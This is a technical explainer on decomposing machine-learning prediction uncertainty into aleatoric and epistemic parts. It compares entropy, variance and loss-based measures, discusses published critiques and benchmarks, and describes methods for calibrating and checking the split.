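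Suppose two equally probable models each give a probability that the label is 1. In all three cases below, the average is 0.5:

| The two models' probabilities | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |

In the last case, each model assigns a probability of 90% to its answer, so each prediction has an entropy of 0.325. Each prediction's divergence from the average is 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 log(0.9/0.5), or 0.368.

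Mutual information is symmetric, so it is also the amount by which one label is expected to reduce uncertainty about θ. When the two models give a label of 1 probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, the entropy over which model is right starts at 0.693. A label of 1 raises the probability of the second model to 0.9, and a label of 0 does the same for the first. Either label leaves an entropy of 0.325, a drop of 0.368. This makes mutual information useful for choosing which examples to label next, and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* discusses it as the BALD score.

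### Splitting the variance

For two categories, the law of total variance works as well. If p is the probability of label 1 under a given model, the variance of the label under that model is p(1 − p), so

Var(y) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p).

For the models at 0.1 and 0.9, this is 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16. The epistemic share is 64%, compared with 53% when entropy is the measure.

As with numerical outcomes, the epistemic variance is the covariance between two observations at the same input. If two people independently label the same photograph, the probability that both choose label 1 is (0.1² + 0.9²)/2, or 0.41. The probability that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads is 0.25, and the difference of 0.16 is the covariance.

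Sale and colleagues extend this to more categories by treating each label as a separate yes-or-no question. Suppose one network gives cat, dog and horse probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and another gives 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1:

| Label | Average probability | Total variance | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.45 | 0.2475 | 0.125 | 0.1225 |
| Dog | 0.45 | 0.2475 | 0.125 | 0.1225 |
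| Horse | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 0.585 | 0.34 | 0.245 |

Renumbering the animals doesn't change any of these values, so the method avoids the problem that made variance unsuitable for categories. It also shows which categories the networks' predictions disagree on. Here they agree on horses but not on cats and dogs, so resolving the disagreement calls for more photographs of cats and dogs.

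Sale and colleagues illustrate this with an ensemble that classifies body scans. For one patient, the epistemic uncertainty was negligible for melanoma but high for lung cancer and lymphoma, so they suggest that an expert could label more scans of only those two diseases. When they used the summed measures to rank whole images, the choice of measure mattered little. In one test, they trained an ensemble on pictures of clothing and used its epistemic uncertainty to detect handwritten digits, with an AUROC of 0.882 for variance and 0.895 for mutual information.

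Grünefeld and colleagues use the variance version for language models. They estimate the epistemic part as the squared gradient norm and the aleatoric part as p(1 − p), where p is the probability from the single trained model. They assume that p equals the posterior average, but then p(1 − p) is the total variance, which overstates the aleatoric part by the epistemic variance. For example, if two equally weighted models give probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, their average is 0.5, so p(1 − p) is 0.25, while the aleatoric variance is 0.09.

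### Objections to mutual information

Grünefeld and colleagues chose variance because of a critique by Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. The critique lists properties that any measure should have and argues that entropy and mutual information lack several of them. Sale and colleagues later checked both kinds of measure against a slightly extended list. For the main requirements, the results are:

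| Requirement | Entropy version | Variance version |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic uncertainty is zero only if one set of probabilities is certain to be right | Met | Met |
| Epistemic uncertainty is highest when all sets of probabilities are equally plausible | Not met | Not met |
| Spreading the candidates out around the same average raises epistemic uncertainty | Met | Met |
| Moving all the candidates towards equal odds raises aleatoric uncertainty | Not always met | Met |
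| Moving all the candidates by the same amount leaves epistemic uncertainty unchanged | Not met | Met |

The main objection rests on the second requirement. Suppose a learner has seen no data and considers every value of p between 0 and 1 equally plausible. Wimmer and colleagues would expect nearly all of this learner's uncertainty to be epistemic. But the total of 0.693 nats splits into 0.5 aleatoric and only 0.193 epistemic. Switching to variance barely helps, since the epistemic part is then 1/12 out of a total of 1/4, or one third.

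The two versions differ most clearly on the last requirement. Two models at 0.4 and 0.6 have a mutual information of 0.020 nats, while two models at 0 and 0.2 have 0.075, though both pairs are 0.2 apart. The variance of p is 0.01 in both cases. Wimmer and colleagues shift an even spread of candidates from the range 0.3–0.7 to 0.45–0.85. They report that the mutual information doubles, from 0.04 to 0.08 bits, but integrating the entropies directly gives a much smaller rise, from 0.039 to 0.043 bits.

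It isn't obvious that a measure should ignore such shifts. Forecasting a probability of 0.4 when the truth is 0.6 is a moderate error, but forecasting 0 when the truth is 0.2 means calling an event impossible when it happens one time in five. If the second error is worse, then being unsure between models that predict 0 and 0.2 is also worse than being unsure between models that predict 0.4 and 0.6.

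Mutual information meets the third requirement, although Wimmer and colleagues also claimed that it doesn't, and Grünefeld and colleagues repeat this. Sale and colleagues prove that spreading the candidates around a fixed average always raises mutual information, because the divergence from a fixed average is a convex function of the prediction. Wimmer and colleagues' example replaces two candidates at 0.45 and 0.95 with an even spread from 0 to 1. This changes the average from 0.7 to 0.5, so it doesn't test the requirement. Even so, the mutual information rises from 0.168 to 0.193 nats.

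Another objection is that the aleatoric term, the average entropy, is the learner's current estimate of the noise and can be too high or too low. A learner who starts with every p equally plausible estimates 0.5 nats. If p is really 0.95, the estimate will fall towards 0.199 as data arrive, and if p is really 0.5, it will rise towards 0.693. Wimmer and colleagues trained ten-network ensembles on a standard set of small colour photographs. The aleatoric estimate was 71% of its maximum with 1% of the training images and 5% with all of them, although the photographs had not become any less ambiguous.

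They conclude that the two terms perhaps should not add up to the total. If total and epistemic uncertainty both start at the same maximum, the aleatoric part must start at zero for the sum to hold, even when the labels are noisy. They suggest that the total minus the epistemic part may be only a lower bound on the true noise. This argument relies on the disputed idea that epistemic uncertainty must start at its maximum. All three terms in the identity are averages over what the learner believes, so the identity implies nothing about the true noise.

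### A learner with two candidates left

Wimmer and colleagues also object that mutual information reaches its maximum, log 2, for the learner split evenly between p = 0 and p = 1. This learner knows a great deal, because it has excluded every value in between. In their view, mutual information measures conflict between the candidates, whereas epistemic uncertainty should measure ignorance. Kirchhof and colleagues point to a public argument on Twitter between the two camps and consider both positions equally well grounded.

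The split learner needs one label to find the right value of p, while a learner who starts with every value equally plausible needs about a hundred labels to bring the standard deviation of p down to 0.05, if p is near 0.5. This difference is the clearest reason to call the second learner more ignorant.

Supporters of mutual information can answer that the task is to predict the next label, which the split learner could do perfectly after learning p. The other learner would still face an average entropy of 0.5 nats after learning p, so not knowing p accounts for little of the difficulty.

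The two learners can also be compared on how much they have to learn from several labels for the same input. This is the mutual information between p and all the labels together:

| Number of labels | Split between 0 and 1 | Every value equally plausible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.193 |
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.330 |
| 7 | 0.693 | 0.716 |
| 100 | 0.693 | about 1.9 |

The split learner has more to learn than the other learner when there are up to six labels, and less when there are seven or more. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many observations the measure should cover, which is one in the standard formula.

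Wimmer and colleagues' requirements cannot settle the matter in favour of ignorance, because two of them conflict. The learner who finds every value equally plausible becomes the split learner if we replace each candidate p with 1, with probability p, or 0, with probability 1 − p. This keeps the average the same but moves the candidates further apart, so under the third requirement the epistemic uncertainty must rise, or in a weaker version at least not fall. Any measure that meets this requirement must therefore rank the split learner at least as high as the learner who has excluded nothing. Kirchhof and colleagues read the requirements as making the split learner's epistemic uncertainty close to zero, which the third one rules out.

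An even spread also may not represent ignorance. A factory might produce coins whose biases are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Someone who knows this and picks up a coin has the same distribution for p as someone who knows nothing about coins. Wimmer (2025), in *Representing and Quantifying Predictive Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argues that a truly ignorant person could not conclude that all outcomes are equally likely, because that is already an informed statement. On this view, part of the problem is using a probability distribution to represent ignorance. One alternative is to keep a set of possible distributions without weighting them. The person who knows nothing about coins could then say only that the aleatoric uncertainty is between 0 and 0.693 nats.

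### Choosing the measure from the loss

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* defines uncertainty as the loss a person expects from their best available action. Under this definition, the decision the prediction is used for determines how uncertainty is measured.

Suppose the action is to report a number a, and the loss is the squared distance between a and the label. If the label is 1 with probability p, the expected loss is

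p(1 − a)² + (1 − p)a².

This is smallest when a = p, where it equals p(1 − p), the variance. Now let the loss be the negative logarithm of the probability that the report gave to the actual label. The expected loss is

−p log a − (1 − p) log(1 − a),

which is again smallest at a = p, where it equals the entropy. Someone who uses squared error should therefore measure uncertainty by variance, and someone who uses log loss should measure it by entropy.

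Sale and colleagues define the two parts in the same way. The aleatoric part is the loss the person would expect if they could learn the true probabilities before acting, and the epistemic part is how much this knowledge would reduce the expected loss. For the models at 0.1 and 0.9, the best report without this knowledge is 0.5. Learning which model is right would reduce the expected loss from 0.25 to 0.09 under squared error, and from 0.693 to 0.325 under log loss.

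Losses from real decisions can give very different answers. Suppose two equally plausible models put a patient's probability of having a disease at 0.02 and 0.20. If the loss is 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a correct one, the best diagnosis is "healthy" whichever model is right. Learning which is right would change nothing, so the epistemic uncertainty is zero. Now suppose that failing to treat a sick patient costs 10 and treating a healthy one costs 1:

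| What the doctor knows | Cost of treating | Cost of not treating | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the average, 0.11 | 0.89 | 1.10 | Treat |
| The probability is 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.20 | Don't treat |
| The probability is 0.20 | 0.80 | 2.00 | Treat |

Knowing which model is right would reduce the expected loss from 0.89 to 0.50, the average of 0.20 and 0.80. For the same two models and the same patient, the epistemic part is now 0.39, or 44% of the total.

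*Subjective Risk Decomposition* gives the general rule for strictly proper losses, meaning losses for which a person's honest probabilities are the only best report. For any such loss,

uncertainty of the average prediction = average uncertainty of the predictions + average divergence from the average prediction.

The loss determines both the uncertainty and the divergence. Log loss gives entropy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The Brier score, which is squared error summed over the labels, gives the label-wise variances and the squared distance. Squared distance depends only on the difference between two predictions, so it stays the same when both shift by the same amount. The Kullback–Leibler divergence can change under such a shift because it is more sensitive near 0 and 1. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* concludes that the choice of model and loss determines the measures, so researchers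 don't need to argue over axioms to choose them.

This approach mostly assigns more epistemic uncertainty to disagreement than to ignorance. Under every strictly proper loss, spreading the candidates more widely around the same average raises the epistemic part, so the split learner has more epistemic uncertainty about the next label than the learner who has excluded nothing. Ignorance counts for more when the task is to identify p itself. If p could be any of the 101 values 0, 0.01, …, 1, a learner who finds them all equally plausible has an entropy of 4.6 nats about p, while the split learner has 0.69 nats.

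Even for a given loss, "reducible" can be defined in different ways. In the formulas, uncertainty is reducible if the person would remove it by learning the true probabilities exactly. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* instead defines the reducible part by the data the person will actually collect, and treats mutual information as only an estimate of it that can be inaccurate.

### Values that a small ensemble cannot produce

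In practice, people calculate the entropy split from a handful of networks. Christensen and colleagues show that using so few limits the possible results, whatever the networks have learned. Suppose five networks choose between two labels and the aleatoric term is zero. Every network must then be certain, so the only possible votes are 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2, and the epistemic term can only be 0, 0.500 or 0.673 nats. For any other value, at least one network must be unsure, which raises the aleatoric term above zero.

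The restriction matters most for confident predictions. Take an average prediction of 98% for one label and 2% for the other, with a total entropy of 0.098 nats. In a full posterior, all of this could be epistemic, if 2% of the probability belonged to models that were certain of the second label. Five networks cannot represent this, because one network is already 20% of the ensemble. The closest they can come is for four networks to be certain of the first label and the fifth to give the second label a probability of 10%. The fifth network's own entropy then counts as aleatoric:

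| Number of networks | Smallest possible aleatoric term | Largest possible epistemic term |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.065 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.048 |
| 20 | 0.034 | 0.064 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.098 |

With five networks, at least two thirds of the uncertainty in this prediction must appear as aleatoric. The table is based on a rule that, for a given total, the aleatoric term is smallest when at most one network is unsure. Christensen and colleagues prove this rule for two labels and conjecture a similar one for more.

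One uncertain network among N adds at most log(2)/N to the aleatoric term, which is 0.139 nats for five networks and 0.069 for ten. At or below this level, the aleatoric value limits which epistemic values are possible, and Christensen and colleagues warn against interpreting the two as independent. Large networks make many highly confident predictions, so more of their results fall in this region. This may explain part of the drop in the epistemic share that Christensen and colleagues found in larger networks, though they don't consider it the only cause.

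The number of networks, N, also limits the epistemic term, which cannot exceed log N. With five networks the maximum is 1.61 nats, even for a problem with a thousand labels, where the term could otherwise reach 6.9.

A small ensemble can greatly underestimate epistemic uncertainty on average. Suppose half of the posterior probability belongs to models that are certain of label 0 and half to models that are certain of label 1, so the true epistemic uncertainty is 0.693. Two networks drawn from this posterior agree half the time, giving an estimate of 0, and disagree half the time, giving 0.693, so the average estimate is 0.347. Christensen and colleagues correct for this with the jackknife. They recalculate the estimate with each network left out in turn and use the change to judge how much the small sample has lowered it. For two networks, the correction doubles the estimate. This makes the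 average correct in this example, but each single estimate is either 0 or 1.386, which is twice the largest value possible with two labels.

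## Whether the separated estimates measure what they are named for

The formulas that split total variance or entropy into two parts don't guarantee that one part measures noise and the other measures lack of knowledge. Researchers test this by changing something that should affect only one part, such as the amount of training data, or by comparing the estimates with an independent measurement, such as how often people disagree about a label.

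### The expectation set in 2017

Kendall and Gal trained networks on a quarter, a half and all of a data set, then tested them on new images from the same source and on images from an unrelated one. In one task, the network estimated the distance to each point in outdoor photographs, and indoor photographs served as the unfamiliar data:

| Share of training data | Test photographs | Typical error | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
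|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | Outdoor | 5.76 | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Half | Outdoor | 4.62 | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| All | Outdoor | 3.87 | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| A quarter | Indoor | – | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| All | Indoor | – | 0.461 | 4.87 |

Kendall and Gal found that with four times the training data, the epistemic variance on outdoor photographs fell by almost two thirds, while the aleatoric variance hardly changed. On indoor photographs, the epistemic variance was nearly twice as high as on outdoor ones, and the aleatoric variance was slightly lower. They concluded that more data cannot reduce aleatoric uncertainty, and that unfamiliar inputs raise only epistemic uncertainty. The method they used, dropout, does not guarantee that epistemic variance falls as data accumulate.

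The results on their other task contradict part of this conclusion. The network labelled every pixel in road scenes, and the unfamiliar data were again indoor photographs. With the full training set, the aleatoric entropy rose from 0.111 on road scenes to 0.264 on indoor ones. The epistemic estimate rose by a factor of nearly nine, so it was still the better sign of unfamiliar data. On the indoor scenes, the epistemic estimate was slightly higher with all the training data than with a quarter of them, perhaps because a network learns little about indoor scenes from extra road scenes.

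Valdenegro-Toro and Mori's experiment showed that the training data do not determine the noise estimate on unfamiliar inputs, so there is no good reason to expect the estimate to be stable there. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* argues that the 2017 paper introduced misleading ideas, including the claim that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar data.

Kendall and Gal also reported an early sign that the two estimates overlap. They discarded the pixels with the highest uncertainty and measured how precise the predictions were on the rest. The results were very similar whether the model estimated aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. They suggested that when a model includes only one kind, its estimate partly makes up for the missing one. This comparison left open whether a model that includes both would separate them.

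### Estimates that rise and fall together

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared nineteen methods on two sets of photographs, ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, and CIFAR-10, which has small images in ten. Twelve of the methods produce a distribution over class probabilities, so the entropy of their predictions can be split into an average entropy (aleatoric) and a mutual information (epistemic). For each of these twelve, Mucsányi and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the two estimates, which is 1 if both put the images in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated.

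On ImageNet the rank correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods, and on CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.88 for eleven of them. Testing on corrupted photographs, which should mainly raise epistemic uncertainty, lowered the correlations on ImageNet only slightly. Splitting the loss another way, with a separate term for bias, gave similar correlations.

We should expect some correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates. ImageNet contains relatively few ambiguous photographs, so networks have less chance to learn about them, and the same images are then high in both kinds of uncertainty. The softmax function also links the estimates, because both shrink as the predictions approach certainty, even if the networks disagree by the same amount before the softmax. Suppose two networks always differ by 1 in the log-odds of a label, log(p/(1 − p)). If their log-odds are −0.5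 and 0.5, the aleatoric term is 0.663 nats and the epistemic term is 0.030. If their log-odds are 3.5 and 4.5, the terms are 0.096 and 0.002.

To find out how much correlation is unavoidable, Mucsányi and colleagues compared the epistemic estimates with the entropy of labels from several human annotators. The rank correlations were at most 0.45 on ImageNet, and the team concluded that anything much higher is a fault of the formulas. But a few people's labels are a rough measure of ambiguity, and many images have the same label entropy. For nearly all the methods, even the best estimate reached a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.46 with the same labels. A correlation of 0.45 may therefore be close to the highest that this test allows, in which case it is weak evidence of how separate the true uncertainties are.

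Testing each estimate on the other's task gives clearer evidence. If mutual information measured epistemic uncertainty and average entropy measured aleatoric uncertainty, mutual information should be better at detecting unfamiliar images, and average entropy should be better at predicting where people disagree. Mucsányi and colleagues found that average entropy was almost always better at detecting corrupted photographs, and that mutual information predicted human disagreement notably well on ordinary photographs. However, a corruption such as blur can hide the object, which would also raise aleatoric uncertainty. They used corruptions mild enough that they consider the human labels still valid, although these corruptions reduced accuracy by 27%.

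They did find a rank correlation of only 0.15 between the ordinary entropy of a single network and the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training classes. The Mahalanobis method was the best at detecting corrupted images and had no correlation with human disagreement, as one would want from an epistemic estimate. However, it was the only method that had learned from examples of images corrupted at the same strength, and its advantage disappeared at the next strength. A similar method that measures how unusual the features are, but had not learned from such examples, came last with an AUROC of 0.675. The separation therefore seems to come more from training for the task than from the use of distance.

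Most methods did about as well as a single ordinary network on tasks that need only the total uncertainty. Their AUROC for predicting which answers were wrong was within 0.014 of that network's. On ImageNet the uncertainty estimates held up well even when severe corruptions pushed accuracy below 25%, but on CIFAR-10 they got worse as accuracy fell. The ranking of methods differed substantially between the two data sets on nine of the thirteen tasks, so a method that separates uncertainty well on small images may not do so on large ones.

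These networks were trained on plenty of data, and Mucsányi and colleagues note that results could differ with small training sets, where epistemic uncertainty is larger. Language models have a similar problem. In Vashurin and colleagues' tests, the ordinary aleatoric estimate could not identify naturally ambiguous questions.

### Bias counted as noise

One cause of failure is that a network cannot tell its own systematic errors from scatter in the data. Suppose that a network predicts f̂ at some input, where the true function value is f. A new reading is y = f + ε, so its distance from the prediction is

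y − f̂ = (f − f̂) + ε.

Squaring this and averaging over the noise gives

E[(y − f̂)²] = (f − f̂)² + 2(f − f̂)E[ε] + E[ε²] = (f − f̂)² + σ²,

because the noise has mean zero. The two-output network from earlier minimises its loss by setting its noise variance to the average squared error. If the true noise variance is 0.04 and the prediction is off by 0.3, the network will report a noise variance of 0.04 + 0.09, or 0.13, unless it has memorised the readings.

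The epistemic estimate need not reveal the mistake. If every network in an ensemble is off by the same 0.3, their predictions are identical and the epistemic variance is zero. The estimated aleatoric variance is 0.13, but 0.09 of it comes from the wrong function. The total still equals the average squared error of the predictions. A 95% interval for the next reading would extend 0.71 either side of the prediction and contain about 98% of readings, so the usual test of prediction intervals would not detect the problem.

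Methods that help a network learn the mean, such as Seitzer and colleagues' weighted loss, can reduce the bias. Jiménez and colleagues point out that these methods do not change the formula, and that any remaining bias ends up in the noise estimate. Bias remains even when a network is large enough to represent the true function in principle, because penalties on the weights, early stopping and limited data all make the learned function smoother than it should be.

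The simulated function that their networks smoothed over was

f(x) = sin(1 / (5(x + 0.16)³)), with noise variance x⁴.

This function goes through more than seven cycles between x = 0 and x = 0.4, where the standard deviation of the noise never exceeds 0.16. Further right, the function is simple and the noise is large. A good method should therefore give high epistemic and low aleatoric uncertainty on the left, and the opposite on the right.

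With 100 training points, a deep ensemble's bias averaged 0.147 across the test inputs. Its average squared bias was therefore at least 0.022, about three times its estimated epistemic variance of 0.007. The estimated standard deviation of the noise was off by 0.235 on average. With 500 points, this error fell to 0.122 and the average bias to 0.100, but on the left of the input range the ensemble's uncertainty shrank even though its predictions still missed the wiggles in the true function.

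### What the epistemic variance leaves out

Besides bias, epistemic estimates can miss part of the variance that comes from training on limited data, as Jiménez and colleagues found for ensembles. They compared other methods with the same reference, the variance across networks trained on many simulated data sets. The averages over the test inputs were:

| Method | Epistemic variance, 100 points | Epistemic variance, 500 points |
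|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Ensemble trained on random resamples | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Gaussian process | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.009 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 |

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the Laplace approximation gave estimates far above the reference with both sample sizes, and variational inference was above it with 100 points, although Jiménez and colleagues write that all the methods fall below it. They attribute the large values to these methods' failure to learn the function. The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo run also had only 200 draws, so it may not have reached the posterior. Their advice to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds is reasonable for ensembles, but these results don't support it for every method.

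The reference also measures something different from a posterior variance. In the constant-room example, the posterior variance after one reading is 0.8. Of this, 0.64 is the variance of the posterior mean over repeated experiments in the same room, and the other 0.16 is the average squared bias from pulling the estimate towards the prior mean of 20 °C.

An exact posterior therefore includes bias, averaged over the functions that are plausible under its prior. The objection that epistemic estimates omit bias applies to ensembles, which have no such prior, and to Bayesian networks whose prior describes the true function badly. Even with a good prior, the posterior variance accounts for bias only on average. If the room's true temperature were 28 °C, four standard deviations from the prior mean, the squared bias after one reading would be 2.56, over three times the posterior variance.

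Jiménez and colleagues repeated the comparison with real data, predicting the logarithm of the duration of New York taxi trips. They split 1.2 million trips into 100 separate training sets and trained five networks on each. The reference variance was 0.0129, of which 0.0096 came from random choices in training and the rest from differences between the training sets. A deep ensemble trained on 1% of the trips produced an estimate of 0.0083, about a third below the reference. This gap was much smaller than in the simulation.

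The ensemble estimated the noise in the taxi data at 0.1222, nearly the same as the reference value of 0.1218. The reference came from the same kind of network trained on all the trips, so this comparison would not reveal a bias that persists with more data. The noise estimates were less accurate where the networks' predictions were worse, as the formula for bias implies.

### Estimates of what unlimited data would do

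Even a correct model with exact Bayesian updating can separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty poorly when it has little data. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* treats the average entropy as an estimate of the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data, and mutual information as an estimate of the reduction. Both estimates minimise expected squared error under the posterior, but they are averages over the plausible parameter values, and the quantities under the true parameters may be far from those averages.

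Its tests used a fair coin and a Gaussian variable, for which everything can be calculated. Suppose the learner starts with every probability of heads equally plausible. The results after some typical sequences of tosses, in nats, are:

| Tosses so far | Entropy of the next toss | Mutual information | True fall in entropy after unlimited tosses | True information gained about the coin from one more toss |
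|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, a head | 0.637 | 0.137 | −0.057 | 0.085 |
| 10, with 7 heads | 0.637 | 0.040 | −0.057 | 0.029 |
| 100, with 52 heads | 0.692 | 0.005 | −0.001 | 0.005 |

After a single head, the learner thinks heads is twice as likely as tails. It expects more tosses to lower the entropy of its prediction by 0.137, which is the mutual information. Because the coin is fair, the entropy will actually rise from 0.637 to 0.693. Mutual information cannot be negative, so it can't represent a rise. The errors shrink as data accumulate, but people usually want to know how much uncertainty is reducible when data are scarce.

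Wimmer and colleagues, for example, trained image classifiers whose aleatoric estimate was high with few training images and nearly vanished with all of them. Anyone who trusted the early estimate would have expected little benefit from more images. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* notes that in such cases, assuming that all the uncertainty was reducible would have been more accurate than using mutual information to estimate the reducible part. It also suggests that the correlated estimates in Mucsányi and colleagues' benchmark may result from the same inaccuracy.

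Total entropy often estimates the long-run fall in entropy better than mutual information does. Yet in the paper's experiments, models trained on examples chosen by mutual information performed better than those trained on examples chosen by total entropy. This raises the question of why mutual information works well for choosing which examples to label.

The explanation is that mutual information estimates what the next observation will reveal about the parameters much more accurately than what a long run of observations will reveal, as the last column of the table shows. After one head, its error is 0.05 for the next toss and 0.19 for the long run. Active learning picks one example or a small batch at a time, so the next step is what matters. It also only needs to rank the candidates, and a measure that is too high for all of them can still rank them correctly. *Rethinking Aleatoric and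 Epistemic Uncertainty* does not claim that the short-run estimate is always more accurate, and adds that methods aimed at predictions can do better than those aimed at parameters.

### Calibrating the two parts separately

How much the networks in an ensemble disagree depends on training choices, such as the learning rate and whether each network sees all the data. Engineers rarely make these choices with disagreement in mind, so there is little reason to expect the raw split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty to have the right proportions. The common correction, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds by a constant, which cannot fix an ensemble that has too much of one kind of uncertainty and too little of the other.

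*JUCAL* uses two constants instead. For two categories, each network's log-odds become

[average log-odds + c₂ × (own log-odds − average log-odds)] / c₁.

The constant c₁ is an ordinary temperature, and c₂ stretches or shrinks the disagreement between networks. For two networks with log-odds of 1 and 3, the effects are:

| Adjustment | New log-odds | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and 3 | 0.387 | 0.050 |
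| Temperature doubled (c₁ = 2) | 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.569 | 0.024 |
| Disagreement doubled (c₂ = 2) | 0 and 4 | 0.392 | 0.180 |

In this example, each constant mainly changes one estimate in the intended direction. The method picks the pair of constants that gives the highest probability to the labels in a validation set. A larger c₂ improves the fit if the ensemble is overconfident mostly where its networks disagree, and a larger c₁ improves it if the ensemble is overconfident everywhere.

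The main tests used ensembles of fine-tuned language models on six text classification tasks, each with a full training set and one a tenth of the size. Compared with existing calibration methods, the two constants reduced the negative log-likelihood by up to 15% and made the set of labels needed to include the right one with high confidence up to 20% smaller. On most of the data sets, ensembles of five networks calibrated this way did better than ensembles of fifty calibrated with temperature scaling.

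*JUCAL* also compares the calibrated estimates from the small and full training sets. With fifty networks, the epistemic estimate was clearly lower with the full training set on all six tasks, and with five networks it was lower on five of the six. The aleatoric estimate showed no consistent trend. Kendall and Gal led people to expect this pattern, but Wimmer and colleagues' uncalibrated ensembles did not show it.

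Still, only the average prediction is scored against the validation labels. The labels can help correct the balance when disagreement varies from input to input, as it usually does. They help much less if the networks disagree by about the same amount on every input, because several pairs of constants could fit almost equally well. And if all the networks make the same error, they don't disagree, so scaling up their disagreement has no effect.

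### Learning the noise from human disagreement

Another approach is to estimate the two parts from different evidence. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) describes a text classifier that first predicts intermediate concepts, such as whether a restaurant review praises the service. Five small networks predict each concept, and the variance of their predictions is the epistemic estimate. A separate output, trained on the annotators' disagreement about each text, gives the aleatoric estimate. At test time the model's only input is the text.

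They checked whether the epistemic estimate was higher on wrong answers and whether the aleatoric estimate was higher where annotators disagreed. The rank correlations for the smallest version of their model and for an ordinary deep ensemble were:

| Texts | Epistemic estimate and errors: new model | Deep ensemble | Aleatoric estimate and disagreement: new model | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
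| Restaurant reviews | 0.251 | 0.201 | 0.742 | 0.345 |
| Emotions | 0.089 | 0.056 | 0.183 | 0.112 |
| Hate speech | 0.234 | 0.195 | 0.412 | 0.267 |

The correlation of 0.742 is well above any in the ImageNet tests, but the model had learned to predict the same kind of disagreement that the test measured. The result shows that a network can learn to predict disagreement from text when it has suitable labels, not that the usual formulas would find the noise without them. The correlation on emotions was low even with this training. The new model was also two to three percentage points less accurate than the deep ensemble on all three data sets.

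The evidence for the epistemic estimate is weaker. Its correlations with errors are small, and errors don't isolate epistemic uncertainty, because a model also makes mistakes on texts that are truly ambiguous. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that the two estimates cannot collapse into one because they come from different parameters, but both use the same description of the text from a frozen language model. They can still rise and fall together if unusual texts are also the ones people disagree about. The separate training does give the aleatoric estimate a target outside the model, so people can check it.

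### Checking a split

Repeated measurements are the most direct check because they separate noise from bias without relying on the model. The network that is off by 0.3 reports a noise variance of 0.13 when the true value is 0.04. Ten new readings at the same input would have a sample variance between 0.012 and 0.085 in 95% of cases, clearly below 0.13. Their average would have a standard error of about 0.06, small enough to detect the 0.3 error in the prediction.

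For categories, the equivalent is to have two people label each item independently. If label 1 has probability p, they disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the aleatoric variance. Suppose an ensemble's networks are evenly split between probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 on a group of photographs. Pairs of annotators should disagree on about 18% of the photographs if the aleatoric variance of 0.09 is right, but on about 50% if both labels are really equally likely for each photograph.

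Held-out prediction intervals test the total uncertainty, so they can have good coverage even when the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is wrong, as in the example with 98% coverage. Intervals for averages are a stricter test. The same ensemble's interval for the average of 25 new readings at one input would extend only 0.14 either side of its prediction, because the ensemble treats all its uncertainty as independent noise. The actual average would be about 0.3 away from the prediction. Where there are no repeated readings, an analyst can look at held-out errors at neighbouring inputs. If they tend to have the same sign, they are not independent noise. The analyst can also check coverage separately for inputs with high and low epistemic estimates, since intervals that are too narrow in one group can be offset in the overall coverage by intervals that are too wide in the other.

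A learning curve tests the epistemic estimate by comparing it with how much the error falls as data are added. Under a model's own beliefs, more data can reduce the average squared error by at most the epistemic variance. In Kendall and Gal's distance task, the squared error fell by 18.2, from 33.2 with a quarter of the data to 15.0 with all of them, but the epistemic variance with a quarter of the data was only 7.73. Kendall and Gal do not give the units of the variances. If they match the units of the errors, the estimate had the right trend but was less than half as large as it should have been.

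With a large data set, people can also train models on separate portions, as Jiménez and colleagues did with the taxi trips, and see how much the predictions differ. None of these comparisons can show that the remaining error is noise, because part of it may come from a model that is too simple, as with the straight line fitted to y = x².
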